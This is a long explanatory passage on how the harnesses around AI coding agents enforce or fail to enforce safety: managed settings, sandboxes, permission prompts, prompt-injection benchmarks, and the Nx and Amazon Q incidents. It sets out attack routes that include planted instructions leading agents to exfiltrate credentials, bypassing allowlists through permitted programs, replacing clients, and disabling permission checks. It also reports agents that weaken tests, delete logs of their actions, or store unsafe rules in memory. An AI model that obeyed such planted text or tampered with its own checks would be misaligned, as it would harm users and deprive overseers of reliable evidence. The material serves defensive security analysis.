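### The instructions in Anthropic's chat product

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on subjects outside programming, comparing the model on claude.ai, its consumer chat product, with the model reached through the API, which developers use to connect their own programs to it. The model had Anthropic's system prompt on claude.ai and no system prompt in the API tests. Users can't edit the claude.ai prompt because Anthropic supplies it from its own servers, but the comparison still shows what the same model does with and without instructions.

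| Test of Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless response | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Benign requests refused | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Risky requests about disordered eating that got a harmless response | 96.89% | 99.67% |
| Appropriate conversations, child safety | 86% | 99% |
| Appropriate conversations, suicide and self-harm | 69% | 90% |
| Appropriate conversations, elections | 91% | 91% |

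The first two rows cover single requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas. The rate of harmful responses fell by 60%, from 3.66% to 1.46%, while refusals of benign requests rose about fivefold from a very low level. Sonnet 5's harmful responses also fell, from 3.35% to 0.80%, and its refusals of benign requests rose from 0.59% to 1.54%.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects are harmful. With Opus 5, the instructions would prevent about 22 harmful responses and cause about 376 refusals of legitimate requests, or 17 refusals for every harmful response prevented. The numbers of prevented responses and added refusals would be equal only if about 15% of the requests were harmful. A provider might still accept the tradeoff, because a harmful answer could contribute to someone's death, while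 a refused question about medication is usually an annoyance. The benign prompts in the test also concern sensitive subjects, so questions on everyday subjects are much less likely to be refused.

In the conversations in the last three rows, another Claude model played a user with a persona, goals and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. The largest improvements came in suicide and self-harm and in child safety, where Anthropic had added instructions to correct faults it had already found. For example, Opus 5 gave overly long answers to people in distress and sometimes suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute, so Anthropic changed the claude.ai prompt to discourage both. The margins of error on the suicide and self-harm results are wide (±9 points), but the other models in the card that run on claude.ai also improved by more than 20 points.

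A system prompt doesn't make a model more careful about everything. The election results didn't change for Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 scored 4 points lower on claude.ai, a difference within the margins of error.

Anthropic uses the prompt partly as a quick repair until it can retrain the model. Its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had largely dealt with the problem by updating the claude.ai prompt, and said it was working on fixing it in training for future models.

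Until such a fix arrives, the repair does not reach people who use the model through another company's program. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards where their users may be in distress. Developers can copy Anthropic's own instructions, because it publishes the system prompts of its chat product, in an archive that goes back to July 2024 according to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. A developer who doesn't copy them may leave out a safeguard without meaning to, and a user in distress probably won't know that claude.ai would have answered differently.

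### Instructions written by an attacker

Someone who controls the harness can also replace the instructions with hostile ones. A test in the Opus 4.5 card includes such attacks. Gray Swan, an outside security company, drew them from a competition in which thousands of people tried to make AI agents misbehave, and chose those that had worked against several models.

Gray Swan first tested only indirect attacks, then added direct ones, which included overriding the system prompt, supplying false reasoning and manipulating the session record. A modified client could attempt all three. Adding the direct attacks raised the attack success rate for every model tested. Opus 4.5 still resisted better than its competitors, but Anthropic warned that determined attackers with enough time would probably do better than the results suggested.

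Anthropic stopped reporting the direct attacks in the Opus 4.6 card, saying that this part of the card concerned outsiders who hijack a user's agent. In the Opus 5 card, it replaced the benchmark with a newer one that covers only indirect attacks. The newer results help programmers assess the risk from malicious web pages, but they provide little evidence of how the model behaves when a malicious programmer has rewritten the system prompt.

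The Opus 5 card also reports Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour, in which Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. Its remaining failures tended to involve harmful requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. An ordinary user can supply such a pretext, and someone who writes the system prompt can build it into the whole conversation.

The malicious coding tests leave out another advantage that real attackers have, which is that they can adapt to a refusal. Anthropic sent each prompt ten times without changing it after a refusal. A real attacker can rephrase the request, divide it into innocent-looking parts or ask again. If each attempt independently has a one-in-twenty chance of success, someone who keeps asking will need twenty attempts on average. A low failure rate therefore offers more protection against someone who asks once than against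 someone who keeps trying.

Repeated attempts leave records on Anthropic's servers. The Opus 4.5 card says Anthropic monitors extensively for malicious coding and acts against accounts when necessary. The refusal rates don't reflect this monitoring, which could stop an attack after the model had already answered some of the requests.

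## Company policies enforced on developers' machines

A company that gives its programmers Claude Code may want stricter limits than Anthropic's own. It might forbid the agent to read files that contain passwords, or stop programmers from turning off permission prompts. Claude Code's managed settings let an administrator write these rules once and apply them to everyone who signs in through the company. The client on each laptop enforces the rules, so they work only if each programmer runs a client that applies them.

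### From the administrator to the laptop

Anthropic offers central management to customers on its Team and Enterprise plans. An owner of the customer's account writes the policy in a web console. The policy can list commands the agent may not run, and it can make the client ignore permission rules that programmers have written for themselves. Each client fetches the policy from Anthropic's servers when it starts, then checks for changes every hour while running. Most changes take effect without a restart.

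The client also caches the policy on the laptop. At the next start, it applies most of the cached policy immediately and fetches a fresh copy in the background. It waits for the server to confirm some values before applying them, including those that determine which server it contacts and which credentials it uses. Otherwise, someone who tampered with the cache could redirect the request that would have corrected it.

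In Claude Code, managed settings override almost everything else, including the programmer's own settings and any settings file in a project's folder, although a stricter value from a lower-priority source sometimes still applies. This protects a programmer who downloads a project whose author has included permissive settings.

A rule banning a command that connects to the internet may still miss the same action written differently, because the rule matches the command's text. Anthropic points administrators to the sandbox's network controls for a limit that doesn't depend on wording.

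A policy can also make laptops run programs, such as an audit script after every file edit. Someone who took over an owner's account could use this to run code on every programmer's machine. In an interactive session, the client therefore shows the programmer any such settings for approval and exits if she refuses. This check runs on her laptop and protects her from misuse of her employer's console.

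### A new laptop that cannot reach the server

If Claude Code cannot fetch the company's policy the first time a programmer starts it on a new laptop, by default it opens the session anyway and warns her that no remote policy applies. Her own settings still work, as does any policy the company has stored on the laptop. Engineers call this default "failing open" because a fault removes the restriction. Under a stricter setting, the client "fails closed", meaning that it waits for a fresh copy of the policy and exits if it cannot get one.

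An administrator can turn on the stricter behaviour with a line in the policy, but this has no effect on a new laptop that has never received the policy. The company can solve this by installing the line on the laptop before handing it over. Once the client has fetched the policy, it stores the line with the rest of the policy and follows it at later starts. Anthropic can also require the policy for an organisation, in which case the client won't start a session without either the policy or a recent copy.

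On a laptop that has fetched the policy before, the default is less permissive, because the client falls back on its last copy. That copy may be out of date, so if an administrator banned a command this morning, the agent could still run it on that laptop until a fetch succeeded.

Failing closed means that a fault in the policy service would stop every programmer from starting a session. Failing open often leaves only a small gap in enforcement, because Claude Code gets the policy from the same address as the model, so a laptop that is completely cut off cannot get answers from Claude either. The gap is larger if the connection fails at startup and then returns, because the session may run without the policy until the next hourly check. Even when nothing fails, a first session can open before the policy arrives. The client waits up to five seconds if the programmer has just signed in, and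 otherwise doesn't wait.

The same choice arises when the client receives a policy that contains a mistake. Soldani (2026) writes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that, with some exceptions, the client treats an unusable list of permitted things as empty, so nothing is permitted, and drops an unusable list of forbidden things, so nothing is forbidden. He advises administrators to write any rule that must hold despite a typing error as a list of what is permitted.

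Soldani's own first edition shows how easily an administrator can get this wrong, because it printed a sample policy with two errors. One line was meant to limit the catalogues from which programmers could install add-ons, but its value was of the wrong type. As a result, newer clients blocked every catalogue, including Anthropic's, while older ones ignored the line. Another line was meant to restrict the agent to outside tool servers on the company's approved list, but the policy contained no such list, so the client admitted every server that the company hadn't banned. An administrator who copied the policy might have believed that both restrictions were working.

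### What the settings cannot enforce

Anthropic describes its server-delivered settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". An attacker can't cross a security boundary just by changing things they already control. Anthropic adds that on an unmanaged device, a user can bypass the settings without administrator rights. An unmanaged device is one that the company setting the policy doesn't configure, such as a contractor's own laptop. Its owner controls the client and the cached policy, and can run a different program altogether.

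The hourly check repairs only some kinds of tampering. According to Anthropic, an edit to the cached policy lasts until the next successful fetch. Managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so they don't cover a programmer who calls the model from another tool. An altered client might also never fetch the policy, or fetch it without applying it. The stricter startup setting doesn't prevent this, because it relies on the client to shut itself down.

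Soldani writes in his summary that a managed policy is the only layer of control a user "cannot unset". This is true of the settings inside Claude Code, where nothing the user writes can override a managed value, but not of the laptop as a whole, as his chapter on company policy makes clear.

The settings are still useful to an employer whose staff don't want to evade them. They prevent careless choices and apply the company's rules without requiring programmers to learn how to configure the agent. They also make evasion more deliberate. A programmer who switches off a prompt may not have known that her employer wanted it on, but she would find it harder to claim ignorance after replacing the client.

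### Stronger places for the same rule

A company might not want coding agents to change its payments code, which it keeps on a shared repository server. It could use the managed settings to forbid agents from pushing changes to that repository. But a replacement client could ignore the rule, and the server would accept the changes if the programmer's account had permission to make them.

The company could put the policy on its laptops through device management software, which lets an employer configure machines remotely. The operating system then prevents ordinary users from editing the policy. Anthropic recommends this where a company needs stronger guarantees. A programmer with administrator rights can still change the policy, although the management software can restore it on a schedule. A replaced client could also ignore the policy, since the operating system protects the file but doesn't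 make every program obey it. To prevent that, the company would also have to control which programs its employees can run.

Companies that use both delivery methods may get less protection than they expect. By default, Claude Code takes most of its policy from the highest-ranked source and ignores the others, and the server ranks above the device. A short policy in the web console could therefore override a much stricter one on the laptop. Administrators can choose to combine the sources instead.

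A company can also restrict which accounts employees use from its network. Anthropic offers this as Tenant Restrictions. In controls of this kind, the company's network equipment usually labels each request with the organisation it permits, so that the provider can reject accounts belonging to anyone else. This can stop an employee from sending company code to Claude through a personal account, whatever client she uses. It doesn't protect the payments repository, because a replaced client could sign in with the approved account and ignore the managed settings. The control also covers only traffic that passes through the company's network.

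A company has more control if it runs a gateway, a server between its programmers' clients and the model provider. In Anthropic's version, as Soldani describes it, programmers sign in with their company identity and receive short-lived credentials, while the credential for the model provider stays on the company's infrastructure. The gateway controls which models each group may use. If the company disables an employee's identity, that employee loses access within an hour by default.

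A replaced client cannot bypass the gateway's checks by editing files on the laptop, because the laptop doesn't hold the provider's credential. It could still use an employee's valid sign-in to reach any model her group is allowed to use, then run the model's proposed commands on her laptop without the company's restrictions. The gateway also delivers the managed settings to the official client, but a replaced client could discard them. An employee could avoid the gateway by using a personal account, unless the company's network blocked such accounts.

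The official client fails closed if it cannot reach the gateway at startup, exiting after about ten seconds. The gateway's spending limits fail open by default if its database is unavailable, so programmers can keep working but may exceed their budgets. The gateway can also send settings that run commands on laptops. To protect against a false gateway, the official client normally connects only to one at a private network address, and it checks that the gateway's certificate hasn't changed. Someone who installs a modified client might lose that protection.

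The rule for the payments code is most dependable when the repository server enforces it. If the programmer's account has no permission to change that repository, the server will reject her changes whether they come from Claude Code, a fork or commands she types herself. This comes closest to the reference monitor described earlier, because the check is outside the user's control and applies to every change sent to the repository. A replaced client could still read and copy any code the account can read, and it could damage the copy on the laptop.

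The server cannot easily distinguish a programmer from an agent using her account. A company that wants to let her, but not her agent, edit the payments code could give the agent a separate account with fewer permissions. That works if the agent runs on another machine, but on her own laptop, a replacement client might find and use her credentials instead. The company could avoid having to tell them apart by requiring a second person to approve every change to the payments code.

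Credentials for other systems need similar treatment. If a laptop holds a password that allows deletion of the customer database, a rule in the agent's settings is weak protection. A read-only password would prevent the deletion, though a replaced client could still copy any records it could read.

### How OpenAI handles the same problem

OpenAI's Codex has a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. An administrator might require a sandbox but let programmers choose whether it only allows reading files or also allows writing in the project folder. If a programmer asks for a forbidden value, Codex uses a permitted one and notifies her.

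Like Claude Code, Codex can fetch the policy from its maker's servers or read it from the device, but it combines the two sources differently. The server's value takes priority for each setting, and the device's policy can fill in anything the server's policy leaves out. A company that puts a sandbox rule on the device and a web search rule on the server therefore gets both without choosing a special option.

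OpenAI also signs the cached copy and gives it an expiry date. The signature lets an unmodified client detect an edited copy and request a new one. But a modified client could skip the check, and anyone can modify the command-line client because OpenAI publishes its source code.

Much the same would happen on the new laptop with Codex. According to OpenAI, the client tries several times to fetch the requirements, and if it has no valid copy and cannot get one, it continues without that layer of requirements. The client has not always handled this failure the same way, so a company that depends on its behavior would need to test the version its programmers run.

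OpenAI combines requirements from its servers, managed preferences on Macs and local policy files to control how its own staff use Codex (OpenAI, 2026). Its policy allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval before Codex connects to an unfamiliar one. It also ties sign-in to the company's workspace, which makes Codex activity available in the workspace's compliance logs. The client applies many of these limits, so a replacement client might not enforce them.

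When separate security software on the laptop reports a suspicious event, such as an unexpected process or network connection, OpenAI's security team also uses an AI agent to examine the Codex logs. These can include the programmer's original request, the tools Codex used and any approvals. A modified client might send no such logs, but the security software could still detect its activity. If an alert about a coding agent had no matching Codex record, the team would have a reason to check which program had been running.

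## Permission prompts and sandboxes that protect the user

Suppose a programmer asks her coding agent to repair a project's build, and someone has planted a step in the project's notes that tells the agent to upload her passwords. If the model mistakes the step for part of the job, the outcome depends on the harness, which might refuse the command, ask the programmer to approve it, have a second model check it, or run it in a sandbox without access to her passwords or the internet. Products differ widely in how much these safeguards protect her, and someone else may weaken them without her knowledge.

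### Rules, prompts and reviewers

A command rule checks the text of a proposed command against a list. An allowlist names commands the agent may run, and a denylist names commands the harness must block. A command on neither list often triggers an approval prompt.

A prompt helps only if the person reads it, which becomes less likely the more often the agent asks. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes some harnesses that therefore try to make each approval more precise or to ask less often. OpenCode, an open-source agent, analyses the structure of each command, so a user who chooses "always allow" approves one kind of operation instead of everything the same program can do. Codex and Claude Code can have a language model review an action before a person sees it. The Codex reviewer receives a condensed transcript and the exact action planned, and it fails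 closed if it doesn't answer in time or returns a malformed verdict.

OpenHands, another open-source agent, has the model that proposes an action also rate its risk. Text that misleads the model into proposing a harmful command could also mislead it into rating the command as safe. OpenHands can therefore combine this rating with other checks and use the most severe result.

### Matching text and limiting reach

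A command rule checks only the command's text, whereas a sandbox limits what the command and any programs it starts can access.

Permission prompts and sandboxes can cover quite different actions. Roy (2026) reports finding this with his own coding agent in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*. He works on fluid simulation software, and some of its files are confidential. The compiler has to read those files to build the program, but Roy wanted to keep their contents out of the agent's conversation, which leaves the machine. He listed fifteen ways the contents could get into the conversation and classified each by whether his command rules or his sandbox would stop it.

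| What would stop it | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| Both the rules and the sandbox | 2 |
| The sandbox only | 7 |
| The rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

Seven got past the rules because an agent can request the same file in many forms, some of which contain no command or path on the list. The sandbox blocks the file itself, however the request is worded. Only the rules covered one case, the agent's built-in file reader, which runs outside the sandbox.

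All five that neither mechanism covered used programs Roy had already permitted, such as the compiler. If the compiler may open a file, an agent can use it to print the contents instead of compiling them, and neither mechanism can tell the two uses apart.

Roy's counts apply to one configuration. He tried only two of the fifteen, and the harness blocked both. He worked out the rest from the vendor's documentation, his own rules and the way command shells work.

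Text matching can also take a lot of work. His denylist grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks, though it protected the same two locations throughout. It interrupted legitimate work too. In 54 of 64 refusals over seven weeks, the harness refused a whole chain of commands because just one command in it matched a rule.

### Eleven agents, and several with no sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven agent harnesses, using a circulated copy for Claude Code. The harnesses differ most in whether they isolate the commands they run.

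| Harness | Isolation of commands |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox that the user must turn on |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Optional containers or sandbox |
| Hermes | Containers or remote machines if the user chooses them, none for commands run locally |
| Pi | None built in, available through add-ons |
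| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None |

Project size doesn't explain which harnesses lack an operating-system sandbox. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither includes one.

Hermes instead has many command rules. Twelve of them block catastrophic actions, such as erasing a disk, even when the user has turned off approvals. By default, OpenCode allows almost everything inside the project folder and requires the user's approval to access files elsewhere. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool of about a hundred lines, limits only how long the agent works and how much it spends, unless the user turns on confirmations or isolation.

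Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing in their documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The concern is reasonable, since Roy's sandbox didn't cover the agent's own file reader and a user could easily assume that it did. But a user who understands the gap is better off with a sandbox that blocks some attacks than with none, unless it interferes too much with her work.

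Many safeguards are also off by default. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 harnesses. It confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 of the 400 cases, and in 109 of those the user had to enable it. One of the ten, auto-approval, weakens protection, so users are safer when it is off.

### What the mechanisms stopped, and what they cost

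Zhu and colleagues then tested nine of the mechanisms in six harnesses, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. They wrote or adapted 23 programming tasks and planted harmful steps, often disguised as required maintenance, in the materials an agent would read. Separate sets of automatic checks measured how much of the legitimate task the agent completed and how many of the attacker's aims it carried out. The table gives overall results for the harnesses they could test with the mechanism both off and on.

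| Mechanism | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Task checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
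| Permissions for outside tool servers | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Project trust | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each mechanism had its own two to four tasks, so the table can't show which is best. The denylist, for example, did very well against these attacks, but Roy's experience suggests that a list covering every way of reaching a file would be hard to maintain.

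Auto-approval, which skips the prompts, was the only mechanism that made attacks easier. When it was off, a second language model answered the approval requests, so the results don't show how well people would have judged them. With this reviewer, attacks succeeded 0% of the time in Qwen Code and 81.7% in Codex, probably because the harnesses differ in which actions they submit for approval. But the agent in Qwen Code also passed only half of the task checks, compared with 94.6% when auto-approval was on.

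Network isolation and read-only mode stopped nearly all the attacks but also prevented much of the work. Of the 162 task checks that failed because of network isolation, 161 needed a network connection. In one task, the agent had to download a package whose installation would also send data to the attacker. The harness blocked the download, which stopped the theft but left the job unfinished.

A company can limit an agent to the network addresses it needs, but an attacker may be able to use one of them. VentureBeat describes such an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files. Researchers at the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a document that led the agent to send confidential files out through Anthropic's own address, which the sandbox allowed.

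Path restriction, which limits the folders an agent can use, made no difference in Claude Code, where attacks succeeded in 39 of 40 checks both with and without it. In Codex, the restriction lowered the success rate from 100% to zero. The planted steps ran helper programs that changed files outside the permitted folder, and Codex enforces the restriction with its operating-system sandbox. A restriction that covered only the agent's own file tools would miss such programs, which may explain the Claude Code result.

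The command allowlist had a similar weakness. In one test, Qwen Code blocked a malicious checking program because it wasn't on the list. The agent then ran the same program through Python, which was on the list. The agent had already finished the legitimate checks, so running the program did nothing for the task.

Some safeguards improved the agents' work. In the denylist tests, the planted instructions had led agents to copy a secret signing key into their reports, which made the reports unacceptable. Blocking that step protected the key and kept the reports valid. The project trust setting interfered with legitimate work only in Gemini CLI, which refused to start in a folder marked as untrusted. In the other four harnesses, it stopped about a third of the attacks without affecting legitimate work.

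The drawbacks can be greater when the operating system applies several strict limits at once. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 pairings of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. Under the strictest policy, the agent had no administrator rights, could reach only approved network addresses, and could write only to a small set of folders. The limits came from the environment instead of the harness, so an agent couldn't escape them by starting another program.

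In all 12 pairings, the strict policy lowered the success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised the average cost per task, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the policy, which could account for up to 7.9 points of any pairing's loss. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong answer, so the user might not realise that a restriction had caused the problem.

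This experiment included no attacks, so it shows the drawbacks of the limits but not their benefits. Limits of this kind also help someone who installs an altered client, because their enforcement doesn't depend on that client.

### The same model in different harnesses

Zhu and colleagues held the model constant, and the attack rates still varied widely between harnesses. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) varied both the model and the harness. Each of its 128 test cases pairs a legitimate request with a harmful instruction in something the agent has to read. The cases cover six stages of an agent's use, from initial configuration to recovery after an attack. The researchers ran every case three times on 14 combinations of model and harness, and another model, GPT-5.4, judged the results. On a sample of 360 runs, its judgement of whether the attack had succeeded matched fixed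 checks 89.7% of the time.

Across the 14 combinations of model and harness, attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, and the agents completed the legitimate task in 75.0% to 97.6%. Four of the models ran in all three harnesses.

| Model | Attack success in OpenClaw | In Nanobot | In Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
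| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two harnesses. Testing GLM-5.2 in only one harness would therefore not have reliably shown how safe it was in another.

In this small sample, changing the model made about twice as much difference to attack rates as changing the harness. The models' rates, averaged over the three harnesses, range from 24% for MiniMax M3 to 67% for Kimi K2.6, while the harnesses' rates, averaged over the four models, range from 33% to 55%. Safety also depends on the combination of model and harness, since moving from OpenClaw to Hermes made DeepSeek-V4-Pro less safe and the other three models safer.

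Bai and colleagues can't say exactly which harness features caused these differences, but they suggest that the harnesses give the model different information about where text came from and who authorised it. In one case, GLM-5.2 handed over newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but rejected the same request in Nanobot.

Recognising an attack didn't reliably prevent it. A model's warning protects the user only if the model or the harness then stops the action. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%. In Hermes, it identified a risk in 61.9% of runs, and attacks succeeded in 23.8%.

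Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection also depends heavily on the environment it works in. According to VentureBeat's account of the system card, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded much more often when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on.

| Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface | Attack success |
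|---|---|
| After one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| After 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| After 200 attempts, with extra safeguards | 57.1% |

The extra safeguards cut a persistent attacker's successes by about a quarter. VentureBeat doesn't say whether these safeguards ran on Anthropic's servers or in the client, so it's unclear whether a modified client would lose them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded long before the 200th attempt. The lower figure of 78.6% suggests that some attacks kept failing no matter how often they were repeated.

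### Two harnesses turned against their owners

In HarnessRisk, attacks succeeded most often at the configuration stage in all three harnesses. In these attacks, the user asked the agent to set something up, and planted text led it to weaken a security setting in the process. Attackers can also alter a harness before the user starts it, or start it themselves with different settings, as two incidents in 2025 showed.

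In July 2025, someone without authorisation changed the code of Amazon's Q extension, which adds a coding agent to a programmer's editor. The change added instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon distributed it in an official release. Amazon said an error in the inserted code had prevented it from running, and published a clean version.

The people who installed the altered extension received it as an ordinary update from its maker, unlike those who went looking for the leaked Claude Code source and downloaded malware posing as it. As with an altered copy of Claude Code, they couldn't have relied on the extension's own prompts. A container or restricted user account that a programmer had set up separately would still have limited the damage on her machine, but to protect her cloud resources, she would have needed to keep powerful cloud credentials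 away from the agent.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. When a programmer installed one, it searched her computer for passwords and keys. It also looked for coding agents already installed on it, started them with their permission checks disabled, and told them to find files worth stealing.

The Nx attackers used options that the agents' makers had provided for people who wanted to work without interruptions, so they didn't need to rewrite any agent's code. Malware running under a programmer's account could start the agent with prompts turned off, even if she had never turned them off herself. A sandbox that the agent starts for itself has the same weakness if a launch option can turn it off. Hermes's twelve permanent rules, which block destructive commands, would still apply but wouldn't stop a search for passwords.

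The model might still have refused to look for someone's credentials, and the provider could have blocked the request on its servers. An employer's policy that prevented staff from disabling prompts could also have helped, as long as the malware started the official client. But the malware was already running with the programmer's permissions and could read many of the same files without an agent. The agent mainly saved the attackers from writing a program that recognised valuable files on every kind of machine.

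### Agents that edit their own harness

An agent may also change its harness because its developers want it to. A harness designed for one model often works badly with another, and adjusting it by hand takes time. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes systems that automate this work. They study records of failed tasks, propose changes to the harness's code, test those changes on other tasks, and put the successful ones into use. The model's weights stay the same.

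Some of the resulting changes make an agent more careful. These systems have repeatedly produced a check that runs before the agent stops and confirms that the required files exist and the tests pass. Some have also added code that detects when the agent keeps repeating a failed command and makes it try something else.

Whether a safeguard survives this process depends on what the system rewards. Shah and Kathrotia define the goal as maximizing expected task success under two conditions. The harness must stay within a limit on how much text the model processes, and a new version must run properly without doing worse on a separate set of tasks. Neither condition directly limits which files or networks the agent may use. Network isolation reduced useful work by 24.5 percentage points in HarnessSecurity-Bench, so removing it could improve the harness's score if the system measured only completed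 work. To preserve the restriction, developers would have to include attacks in the tests or prevent the system from editing that part of the harness.

Shah and Kathrotia also report that agents sometimes interfere with the evidence used to judge them. An agent that can edit the relevant folders may weaken the tests, delete logs of its actions, or save unsafe rules in its memory for later sessions. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the grading programs and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox.

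Some harnesses already protect part of their own configuration in this way. Codex makes its project settings folder read-only, even when that folder is inside one the agent may edit. At startup, Hermes locks the setting that turns off approvals, so a malicious add-on can't change it during the session. Neither measure would have stopped malware like that in the Nx attack from starting a new session with its own settings.

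## Checking that a request comes from the official client

A programmer who prefers another harness to Claude Code can connect it to Claude with an API key and pay for each token, the small unit of text that models read and write. Heavy users pay much less with a subscription, such as Anthropic's Max plan, which cost $200 a month in early 2026. Subscribers signed in to Claude Code with their Claude account instead of a key. By late 2025, several rival agents were using that sign-in too. AI Central's *Escape Velocity* names OpenCode, Cline and RooCode, whose requests carried labels that led Anthropic's servers to treat them as requests from Claude Code.

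Anthropic stopped this in January 2026. Its servers then had to distinguish Claude Code from programs that imitated it, using only data sent from machines Anthropic didn't control.

### The January block

A developer's blog post, *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, dates the change to about 02:20 UTC on 9 January and says it came without notice. Subscribers using third-party tools got an error saying their credential was "only authorized for use with Claude Code". API keys still worked in every tool.

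Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", according to VentureBeat. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's abuse filters had automatically banned some accounts in error, and said the company was reversing the bans. A wrongly rejected request delays a subscriber by a few minutes, but a wrongful ban also takes away the official client she is paying for.

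In the same week, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude in Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. VentureBeat's sources described this as a separate action under Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. To enforce those terms, Anthropic needed to identify the customer, whichever client they used.

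### Changes to the terms and prices

Anthropic began enforcing the rule before publishing it. According to AI Central, it amended its terms on 19 February to prohibit using subscription credentials in third-party tools. On 19 March it sent legal demands to OpenCode. Dax Raad, OpenCode's creator, responded with a change titled "anthropic legal requests" that removed the Claude sign-in and the label OpenCode had borrowed from Claude Code. The change received 18 thumbs-up and 540 thumbs-down on GitHub, according to the *Crackdown* post.

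In April, Anthropic announced that subscriptions no longer covered third-party tools and offered subscribers a one-time credit of $100 or $200. In May it proposed a compromise in which subscribers would get a monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on their plan, to spend on automated and third-party use at the ordinary price per token. Theo Browne, a software developer, estimated that this would make such use about 25 times as expensive as before.

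The May plan's new credit would have applied to some uses of Claude Code as well as to its imitators. Zed, whose code editor can run Claude Code, told its users that running it there would count against the credit. A subscriber would therefore have paid differently for the same program depending on whether she used it directly or through Zed.

Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that third-party app use still counts against subscription limits. On 7 October the company added monthly credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, which subscribers can use with a key. Since a key isn't tied to one program, they can presumably spend these credits through another harness.

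Despite the pause, Anthropic's terms forbid outside developers from offering a Claude sign-in in their own applications or routing requests through a subscriber's credentials, so what OpenCode had been doing is still prohibited. The terms do let a subscriber sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that another company hosts, which probably explains why the support page does not contradict the ban. A company that includes Claude Code in its product may not modify the program or disable any of its sign-in methods. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these restrictions without notice.

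### The arguments over the block

Shihipar's main reason for the block was that unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. When such a harness fails, its users often blame the model. Missing telemetry is probably part of the difficulty. Claude Code can report errors on the user's computer to Anthropic, but another company has no reason to make its harness do the same, so Anthropic sees only the requests and has little idea what went wrong between them.

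A single official client also makes abuse easier to detect. If nearly all subscription traffic comes from one program, a request that looks different may be a sign that someone has stolen or resold an account. The difference is much weaker evidence if dozens of legitimate harnesses use the same sign-in. Anthropic later gave unauthorised resale as a reason for a different, more controversial check.

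Many critics thought the real reason was money. A fixed price works if most subscribers use far less than they could, but an agent can run all night without a break. One user said on a programmers' forum that a month of Claude Code could easily cost over $1,000 at per-token prices, and the *Crackdown* post gives a range of $1,000 to $5,800 for automated work. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, partly confirmed this view in April when he said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

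Anthropic could have limited its costs by capping the tokens each account uses. Its servers can count tokens without identifying the client, so a cap would work equally well for Claude Code and OpenCode. But a cap low enough to make overnight automation affordable for Anthropic might also inconvenience people who use Claude Code by hand for long hours. Charging by type of use would avoid this, though Anthropic would then need to know what sort of program is sending each request.

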